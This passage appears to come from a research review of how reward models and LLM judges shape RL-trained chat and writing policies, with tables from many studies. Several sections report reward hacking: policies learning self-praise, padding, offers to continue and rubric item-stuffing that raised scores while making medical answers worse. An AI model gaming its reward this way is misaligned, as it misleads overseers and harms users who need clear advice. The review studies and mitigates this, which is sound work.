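The mathematics and code scores barely depend on either choice. Training on chat requests raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics. In contrast, the AlpacaEval 2 scores range from 29.9 to 61.2.

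The effect of the reward on AlpacaEval 2 scores depends on the training prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points when training on mathematics problems and 12.7 when training on questions from many subjects. Switching from mathematics to chat prompts with the same reward model added 26.9. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in the qualities that make a good conversation, so training on such problems can do little to improve those qualities, even with a reward model that scores them well.

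Even training with the verifier seems to improve chat, from 4.3 to about 30, but much of this gain is probably a raw model learning to answer properly. On Arena-Hard, the share of responses that ran into the length limit fell from 25.6% for the starting policy to 3.2% after training on mathematics with the verifier. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, the same training raised AlpacaEval 2 only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1. Bhaskar and colleagues also found little benefit to chat when they trained their fine-tuned Llama policy only on mathematics, as its AlpacaEval 2 score went from 26.8 to 25.3.

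The chat-trained policy outscored the one trained on mathematics with a verifier under both judges Yin and colleagues used. When they switched the judge from Qwen2-72B-Instruct to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Gemini gave all the policies lower scores, which compresses differences. In log-odds, the lead shrank by about a fifth on AlpacaEval 2 but by more than half on Arena-Hard.

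The size of the reward model mattered less than the prompts. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training with two smaller Skywork V2 models, which had learned from the same preference data:

| Reward model | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B (Llama 3.2) | 78.6 | 77.4 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| 4B (Qwen3) | 80.0 | 81.7 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| 8B (Llama 3.1) | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

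The 8B model led by 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and came last on Arena-Hard, where the scores are too close to rank the models reliably. The researchers conclude that a small reward model is enough, which holds for Arena-Hard but is less clear for AlpacaEval 2. Repeating another of their runs with a different random seed changed its AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.5 points, so the 7-point lead may be real.

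Yin and colleagues' experiment is the clearest test of how prompts and rewards affect different tasks, but it includes no creative-writing benchmark or test of explicit constraints. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered both in *RLMR*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,739 writing requests, varying only the reward. One reward was a scalar model trained on 200,000 human comparisons of writing. The other came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which listed each request's constraints and passed a response only if it met all of them.

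| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 6.14 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

ComplexBench tests instructions that combine several constraints. With the same prompts, the writing reward raised writing scores and lowered ComplexBench scores, and the constraint reward did the reverse. So whether writing or instruction following gains more depends at least partly on what the developer rewards, and neither is inherently easier to improve. (The paper's text gives the WritingBench score after training on writing quality as 6.35 instead of 7.05.)

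### Are reward models better at judging writing?

General reward models evaluate both creative writing and instruction following poorly in static tests. These results don't support the explanation that creative writing gains more because reward models evaluate it better.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a test of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and an automatic filter removed those with serious language errors, factual mistakes or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better and the scores differed by at least a point.

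Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing, and 14 language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. The paper contrasts these results with 81.8% for reward models that reason before deciding, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the two other reasoning reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The three average about 65% when calculated the same way as the scalar models' average. Reasoning also didn't generally help the language models used as judges. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%.

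Some of the details are unreliable. Two of the scalar models, from different developers, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same average, which is probably a copying error. The abstract describes the responses as matched for length, but in English the preferred ones averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, so a judge that favored longer responses could have scored higher as a result. The paper also emphasizes how widely accuracy varies by genre, such as 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Those percentages fit a set of only 11 pairs, on which large swings would happen by chance.

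Even so, the scalar models' low scores are hard to reconcile with the training results. One of them was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V1 model, either the one Bhaskar and colleagues used or a closely related version. It picked the better piece of English fiction in 49.0% of pairs, yet training against Skywork V1 raised the two Llama policies' creative-writing scores by 5 and 9 points. The stories a policy writes during training may differ more in quality than these filtered pairs, which would make them easier to rank. Skywork V1 and the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, may also both reward the same qualities, ones the annotators did not favor.

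Reward models can do much better when they train on writing. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, using readers' votes to decide which was better. To make the votes more trustworthy, they kept a pair only if the better story had at least 25% more votes despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. They then removed pairs until the better story was the longer one about half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

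| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Small open models, untrained | 56% to 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Trained LLM judge that reasons first | 72% |
| Trained LLM judge, verdict only | 78% |
| Trained scalar reward model | 78% |

A scalar model can therefore learn to judge stories, so the poor results on WritingPreferenceBench are more likely due to the training data than to the design. Careful data selection mattered more than quantity. When Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter scalar model on 395,000 pairs without the rule about dates, its accuracy levelled off at about 65%.

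Reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench, but the best model on WritingPreferenceBench did use reasoning. The LitBench judges learned to reason by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations. When Raychev and colleagues trained judges this way, the judges were much less accurate than those trained with reinforcement learning.

Reward models judge explicit constraints no more accurately than creative writing, and even most of the top models on RewardBench 2 did poorly at precise instruction following. If accuracy explained the training results, scores should stagnate on both kinds of task. Low accuracy can explain why a policy fails to learn constraints such as avoiding commas, but it doesn't explain why its stories score higher.

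No experiment has tested this explanation in isolation. Neither WritingPreferenceBench nor LitBench involved training a policy. A direct test would need reward models that are equally good overall but differ in how well they judge writing and whether a response follows constraints.

### Benchmarks that resemble the reward

A language model scores the creative-writing responses, and a preference reward model is also trained on judgments of response quality. IFEval and IFBench responses are scored by code, so tone, detail and polish don't affect the results. Training against a preference reward model might therefore raise creative-writing scores more than IFEval and IFBench scores simply because the reward model and the language-model judge give high scores to the same qualities.

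Some results fit this explanation well. InFoBench and IFEval both measure instruction following, but in the checklist experiments, training against Skywork raised the score on InFoBench, where a language model checks the requirements, and lowered the strict IFEval score. Liao and colleagues' constraint reward came from a language model working through a checklist. It raised the score on ComplexBench, which also grades responses through a list of questions, by 9.2 points, while the IFEval score fell slightly.

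These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the grader, because the benchmarks also differ in their requirements. IFEval has many rules about format and word counts, while InFoBench and ComplexBench include requirements about content that code can't check. Yoon and colleagues came closer by grading the same responses with both code and a language model, and the two scores moved in opposite directions. But the two graders measured different things, so this result shows a conflict between two goals, not the effect of grading with code.

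Scoring a benchmark with code evidently doesn't stop a preference reward from helping. A program can check mathematics answers too, yet in Yin and colleagues' experiment a preference reward model improved MATH500 scores almost as much as the verifier did. It may matter more whether the benchmark tests something people usually prefer. People tend to prefer correct solutions, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favor careful reasoning, but few would prefer one email over another because it contains no commas.

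Creative-writing benchmarks also partly measure instruction following, since their prompts often contain requirements such as a word limit. A policy that follows instructions better can therefore earn a higher writing score without writing better prose.

### Room to improve

A policy that already writes well has less to gain. Bhaskar and colleagues' results allow a comparison on Creative Writing v3 of policies trained from several starting points with the same reward model and algorithm. All of these policies respond without reasoning first.

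| Starting model and source of examples | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini | 67.7 | 82.1 | +14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2 | 84.2 | +9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 83.6 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.4 | 72.6 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 60.9 | −1.0 |

The three Llama policies fit this explanation well. Those with lower scores before GRPO gained more, and all three finished between 82 and 84. For these policies, training with the reward model mostly makes up for what the earlier fine-tuning didn't achieve, so the size of the gain reflects that fine-tuning as much as the reward model.

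The Qwen policies don't fit this pattern, since the one with the lowest starting score had the most room to improve but gained nothing. It seems capable of improving, because PPO and DPO raised its score to 69.7 and 70.5 with the same reward model. Room to improve limits how much a policy can gain, but the model and the algorithm determine how much it gains within that limit.

Room to improve also changes how small the creative-writing gain from GRPO looks. One way to allow for it is to measure how much of the gap to a much stronger model each policy closes. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four of the benchmarks:

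| Benchmark | Llama Instruct before GRPO | After GRPO | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 90.3 | 43% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 45.6 | 58.1 | 49% |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 9.9 | 19.9 | 39.3 | 34% |
| WildBench | 12.1 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 84% |

The creative-writing gain is the smallest of the four in points. As a share of the gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, it is similar to the gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and only the WildBench gain is notably different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores aren't a ceiling, so these percentages would change with a different reference model.

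Arena-Hard v2.0 uses a stronger baseline model for hard prompts than for creative-writing prompts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training against the better judge added more than three times as many points on creative writing as on hard prompts, but the gain was only about 1.9 times as large in log-odds. The choice of baseline therefore exaggerates the difference in gains but doesn't account for all of it.

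Neither the baseline nor room to improve can explain the results on instruction following. IFBench has no baseline model, and the Llama Instruct policy's score fell slightly after GRPO even though its starting score of 23.5 left plenty of room to improve.

### Trade-offs between tasks

Some qualities that improve a story make other responses worse. Invented details can enrich a story, for example, but a summary should add nothing to its source. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, measured this conflict by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on creative writing alone, on faithfulness to a source alone, and on both together. In every run, the reward came from another Qwen3-4B model, which they had trained to find unsupported passages in a response and to compare two pieces of writing.

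The first two score columns in the table come from Arena-Hard v2.0. The last two show the percentage of responses with unsupported content (hallucinations) on 831 summaries and 2,556 questions about supplied documents.

| Training | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 16.95 | 11.16 | 7.34 | 3.29 |
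| Writing only | 43.35 | 11.45 | 24.31 | 2.66 |
| Faithfulness only | 9.74 | 5.29 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Both, rewards averaged | 28.83 | 5.63 | 3.73 | 0.90 |
| Both, full *HARPO* method | 27.54 | 12.35 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Training only on creative prompts more than doubled the creative-writing score and hardly changed the score on hard prompts, but it also raised the number of summaries with hallucinations from 61 to 202. The difference in gains is probably another case of a policy improving mainly on the kind of prompt it is trained on. The stronger baseline on hard prompts doesn't explain the difference, which is still large in log-odds (a gain of 1.32 for creative writing and 0.03 for hard prompts).

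Hallucinations increased in summaries but not in answers to questions, so the trade-off is narrower than it appears from the summary figures alone. Length may explain part of the increase, because responses grew steadily during the writing-only run and one unsupported phrase is enough for a summary to count as hallucinated. But if errors occurred at a constant rate per sentence, the summaries would have to be about 3.7 times as long to explain the whole increase.

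The exact numbers may not be reliable. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once. They used the reward model itself to detect hallucinations, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would look more faithful than it was. They also used data from Arena-Hard v2.0 to train the reward model to judge writing, and measured the writing gain on the same benchmark, so the jump to 43.35 is weak evidence of better writing in general.

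The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the writing-only and faithfulness-only runs used different prompts. Liao and colleagues isolated it by using the same writing requests in every run, and they still found a trade-off between writing quality and following constraints.

Both studies reduced the trade-off by changing how they combined the rewards. In *HARPO*, a response earns a reward for its writing only if the reward model finds no unsupported passage in it. The share of creative prompts also falls from 95% to 5% during training. Reversing this schedule raised the creative-writing score from 27.54 to 34.30, but it also raised hallucinations in summaries from 1.08% to 9.64%. Every combination of the two goals scored well below the writing-only policy on creative writing.

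Liao and colleagues lost nothing on writing. They subtract a penalty from every response that breaks a constraint, just large enough to put its reward below the group's average:

δ = ( n · v + n · γ − Σ r ) / ( n − k )

Here n is the number of responses in the group, k is the number that break a constraint, v is the highest writing score among those k, and γ is the minimum distance those k responses must fall below the group's new average. Σ r is the sum of all the writing scores. Suppose three responses have writing scores of 8, 7 and 4, and the one that scored 8 breaks a word limit. With γ at 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2, or 4. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5, so only the response that scored 7, which respects the limit, becomes more likely. If every response in a group breaks a constraint, the method skips the prompt.

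With this penalty, Qwen2.5-32B scored 7.34 on WritingBench, 77.8 on ComplexBench and 87.1 on IFEval, better than the starting policy on all three. Averaging the two rewards instead gave 7.13, 73.9 and 84.0. The policy trained with the penalty also scored slightly higher on WritingBench than the one trained only for writing quality so, at least on writing requests, developers don't have to give up instruction following to get better prose.

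## How much of a higher score reflects a better response?

A policy can gain on a judge-scored benchmark by writing better responses or by adding features that the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as

J = q + b + ε

where q is the response's true quality, b is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Noise averages out over many prompts. Bias doesn't, because it favors the same features every time, and training can raise b as easily as q.

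Nobody can observe q directly, so the researchers built rewards with a known bias. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus if the response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight runs, using four features and two datasets. In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses.

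The table shows three benchmark scores for policies trained on the instruction-following dataset:

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Rubric and a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

With the bonus, the policy scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench, which is scored by code, but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard, so the Arena-Hard score alone would not have revealed the decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge favors some of these habits. In their medical runs, however, self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5.

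### Limiting length during training

Length is the most familiar of these biases. In Nemotron-Cascade, it was one reason the policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter reward model looked better than it was. Benchmarks can adjust for length afterward, but developers can also control it during training.

NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Nano, because responses grew rapidly when it trained the policy against its pairwise judge. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge never scored, so NVIDIA doesn't regard it as reward hacking. For each response in a group, the method calculates

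w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ is the response's length, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. It then subtracts the group's average w and adds half of the result to the reward. It makes this adjustment twice, once for the reasoning and once for the final answer.

Suppose four answers have 200, 300, 400 and 600 tokens. Their values of w are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so their rewards change by about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The shortest answer always gains half a point on the longest, on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5. A long answer can still win if the judge rates it clearly more helpful. But the shortest answer gains the same half point when the shortest and longest answers have 200 and 210 tokens, so a trivial difference in length can decide which of two similarly helpful answers gets the higher reward.

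The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5, and so does the one with the shortest answer, but only if its base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group. This keeps the policy from earning the bonus with short, poor answers. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

### Habits that style control misses

Bhaskar and colleagues also counted two habits subtler than length and lists in responses to AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench prompts, before and after GRPO against Skywork V1. One was ending with an offer to continue, such as asking whether the user would like to hear more. The other was self-praise, such as introducing the response as comprehensive.

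| Change during GRPO | Direct policy | Reasoning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses that end with an offer | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Responses that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Both policies learned to write longer responses, but the direct policy added more than twice as many bullet points as the reasoning policy, while the reasoning policy's self-praise increased almost twice as much as the direct policy's. Style control adjusts for length and markdown, so it would correct for more of the direct policy's changes in style than the reasoning policy's. If a judge gives self-praise higher scores, some of the reasoning policy's lead on Arena-Hard could remain after style control without reflecting better answers.

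The counts don't show how much each habit raised the scores, or that all of them are bad for users. An extra 170 words may contain useful detail, and some people welcome a follow-up question, but self-praise is harder to defend.

### More rubric points, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how far a rubric score can diverge from usefulness. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, using the common reward that adds up points for separate criteria. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on a detailed rubric for each question, the same kind of score that training optimizes. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that training never used, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so any difference between them comes from the criteria, not the judge.

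Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy's response was nearly 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in text.

The researchers could see the cause before training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them with the training reward. Naming one more relevant item, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of rewording the answer. A developer can run the same test on any rubric for much less than a training run costs.

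Limiting the length of responses made them 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. A strong KL penalty raised appropriateness to 49.3, mostly by preventing the policy from learning much.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five broader requirements. A response gets credit for a requirement only if it satisfies every part of it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. A simpler method, in which the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, worked about as well, reaching 36.7 and 34.9. The important change therefore seems to be no longer scoring each item separately. Neither method brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1, partly because ProRubric still adds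 up credit across the broader requirements, which rewards extra material.

### The same rubrics in dialogue and writing

For other kinds of task, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness, including whether the response deals with the main request first and whether it leaves out repetition and unhelpful material. The table shows the average change over three training runs.

| Task | Untrained model | Change with separate items | Change with ProRubric |
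|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, the ordinary rubric reward raised the Arena-Hard score from 12.9 to 17.3 but lowered appropriateness, mostly because responses contained redundant material. Two judges that saw no rubric still preferred the trained policy's responses overall, DeepSeek clearly and GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. Whether this gain is real depends on how much a reader minds the redundancy. With ProRubric, Arena-Hard reached 18.6 and appropriateness hardly changed, so the higher score didn't require the redundancy.

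Writing is the one task where every measure improved. The WritingBench score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 with the ordinary reward and to 67.1 with ProRubric. The Creative Writing v3 score rose from 27.9 to 35.0 with the ordinary reward and to 37.7 with ProRubric. ProRubric scored higher than the ordinary reward on both benchmarks in all three runs. The two judges preferred the policy trained on the ordinary reward to the untrained model in over 98% of the pairs they could decide.

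The researchers don't know why creative writing didn't have this problem. They suggest that the policy may work extra material into a piece instead of adding it at the end. The results make it unlikely that the writing gains were only padding, but they can't show that the stories were good. The general criteria measure focus and fit with the request more than literary quality, and no human readers compared the pieces.

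Rubrics seem safer for choosing examples than for reinforcement learning. The researchers also fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the best of six attempts, as scored by a rubric. Its medical appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its Arena-Hard score was 21.6, higher than with either rubric reward. Fine-tuning gives the model a fixed set of examples to imitate, so it can't keep finding easier ways to earn points.

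### Faults that spread through stories

A preference reward model can encourage bad habits that nobody thought to put in a rubric. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write stories, using a scalar reward model from LitBench. The reward kept rising over 200 steps, but the model's Creative Writing v3 score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

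Their method, Dynalize, looks for such habits while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories along with their reward scores. It can describe one new fault that the high-scoring stories share. A smaller model then checks every story for all the faults on the list, and the reward becomes

r = r_RM − 0.5 · (number of faults found)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A fault comes off the list once no sampled story shows it.

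GLM 5.2 listed 15 faults in all. Some of them, with the step at which each first joined the list, were:

| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds deep but is circular or contradicts itself |
| 25 | Stories far longer than the idea needs, with added scenes and epilogues |
| 30 | A plot that repeats the same confrontation with new villains |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to planetary scale, as with a sheep that holds a continent together |
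| 95 | An opponent who gives in after one short speech |
| 135 | A twist revealing that the hero's harmful act secretly saved lives |

With the penalties, the Creative Writing v3 score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, 5.7 points above the final score of the run without them. Stopping the run without penalties at its best checkpoint would have recovered 4.1 of those points, so most of the final gain comes from avoiding that run's later decline. Late in training, stories from the run with penalties scored lower on the reward model, by 10.9 to 12.2, even though the benchmark judge rated them higher.

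GLM 5.2 graded the stories and had also selected which habits to punish, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. In a parallel experiment on counseling conversations, Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations, and both confirmed the improvement. They didn't repeat this check for stories.

Correcting the reward model was less effective than adding penalties. For counseling, the researchers added about 15,000 comparisons to the reward model's training data, in which the preferred response avoided the listed faults and the rejected one didn't. A policy trained against the new reward model improved on the benchmark at first but still got worse later, and most of the faults it developed were different. The reward model's test accuracy was almost the same before and after the correction (78.5% and 78.6%), so it didn't indicate which faults would come next.

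### Good stories that are all alike

By the end of the run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A judge that reads one story at a time can't detect this repetition, and there is nothing wrong with a single story about a galaxy. Pairwise judging also misses this kind of repetition, as it did with Raychev and colleagues' policy, which opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The Dynalize penalties also apply to single stories, so they can discourage a repeated theme only if it makes each story worse.

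Language models often lose variety after post-training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one family of models through successive training stages and found that post-training narrows the themes, emotions and styles of their fiction. It also cites earlier evidence that RLHF reduces variety more than fine-tuning does, and that base models can beat their post-trained versions at tasks that need unpredictable writing.

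Developers can reward variety directly. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference-training pairs by sampling several responses to a prompt, then preferring an unusual, good one over a common, poor one. Suppose seven of ten stories are about a lighthouse keeper, and the best of these scores 8. If the best of the other three scores 7, the method can prefer it over a weak lighthouse story. Ordinary selection would prefer the best lighthouse story, which reinforces the common theme. Story diversity rose by 74.6% compared with standard training, at similar win rates. *Narrative Flattening* describes a related method by Chung and colleagues (2025), which adds a deviation term to the DPO objective to preserve more of the model's variety.

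The similar win rates suggest that a policy can write more varied stories without writing worse ones. A benchmark based on win rates would therefore have shown almost no difference between a policy that writes many different stories and one that writes only a few. That difference may not matter to someone who asks for one story, but it matters a great deal to someone who asks for ten ideas, or to a teacher whose whole class uses the same model.

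### Judges related to the reward

A benchmark judge that shares the reward model's preferences is weak evidence of improvement, because it also shares the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows a direct comparison. The training reward came from a model in the Doubao family. The researchers graded the policies with another Doubao model as well as with DeepSeek:

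| Judge | Change in coverage | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao, same family as the reward | +17.7 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek | +5.5 | −28.1 |

Doubao, the related judge, measured more than three times the gain and less than a third of the damage that DeepSeek did. The share of the physicians' criteria on which Doubao accepted the response and DeepSeek rejected it rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after, so the policy had moved towards responses that the Doubao models overrate. DeepSeek is imperfect too, but in a separate test it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

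Judging responses with a different model from the one used in training doesn't rule out shared biases if both come from the same developer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that matched frontier models on Arena-Hard had trained against judges that copied an OpenAI model, and the benchmark judge, GPT-4.1, was also OpenAI's. A judge from another developer might have rejected the policy's responses, although unrelated models can share biases too.

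### What blind readers preferred

Human readers have their own biases, but the policy hasn't been trained against them. Bhaskar and colleagues had people blindly rank three responses to each of 50 random WildBench prompts, one each from their direct policy, their reasoning policy and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table compares the rankings with the win rates implied by the models' WildBench scores. The implied win rates are rough estimates that treat each score as a win rate against the benchmark's baseline.

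| Comparison | Implied by WildBench | Blind ranking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning policy against direct policy | 53% | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| Reasoning policy against Llama 70B | 62% | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Direct policy against Llama 70B | 59% | 40% | 28% to 54% |

The rankings support the reasoning policy's WildBench score but not the direct policy's. The direct policy scores well above Llama 70B on WildBench, 33.2 to 16.3, but the readers preferred Llama 70B in 30 of 50 cases. Llama 70B often wrote very short responses, which the readers sometimes liked, for example on mathematics problems. With only 50 prompts, none of the three results is clearly different from an even split, though the result against Llama 70B is hard to reconcile with a true win rate of 59% for the direct policy.

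The researchers don't say who ranked the responses or how many people took part. They also left the pre-GRPO policies out of the evaluation, so it can't show whether training against Skywork V1 improved the responses.

Other human evaluations do show gains from training. Voters in Frick and colleagues' study clearly preferred some of the trained policies to the starting model. Readers also preferred Rajendhran and colleagues' story writer to its starting model, though by a smaller margin than the training judge did. A judge can therefore be right that a model improved but overstate how much.

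### What a sound check looks like

To find out whether a new reward model produces better responses, a developer should compare the policy trained with it to both the model it started from and the policy trained with the old reward model. At least one judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and the model that labelled its training data. If the gain is much smaller with that judge than with the others, part of it probably came from preferences the other judges share with the reward model.

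Comparing scores with and without style control shows how much of a gain is associated with length and formatting. When the score drops a lot under style control, a person should read those responses to check for padding, because the drop alone doesn't prove it. Simple counts of other habits, like the count of offers and self-praise, measure some of what style control doesn't adjust for.

Blind readers are the best protection against errors that all the judges share. If people prefer the new policy 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference, four times as many as in the WildBench test. For medical or legal answers, the readers should have the expertise to notice a missing warning.

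Judging stories one at a time cannot reveal a loss of variety, so developers need to test for it separately. They can sample several stories for each of many prompts and count how often the stories share an opening line, a character's name or a plot. They should run the same test on the starting policy, with the same prompts and sampling settings, because some of the repetition may predate the use of the reward model.
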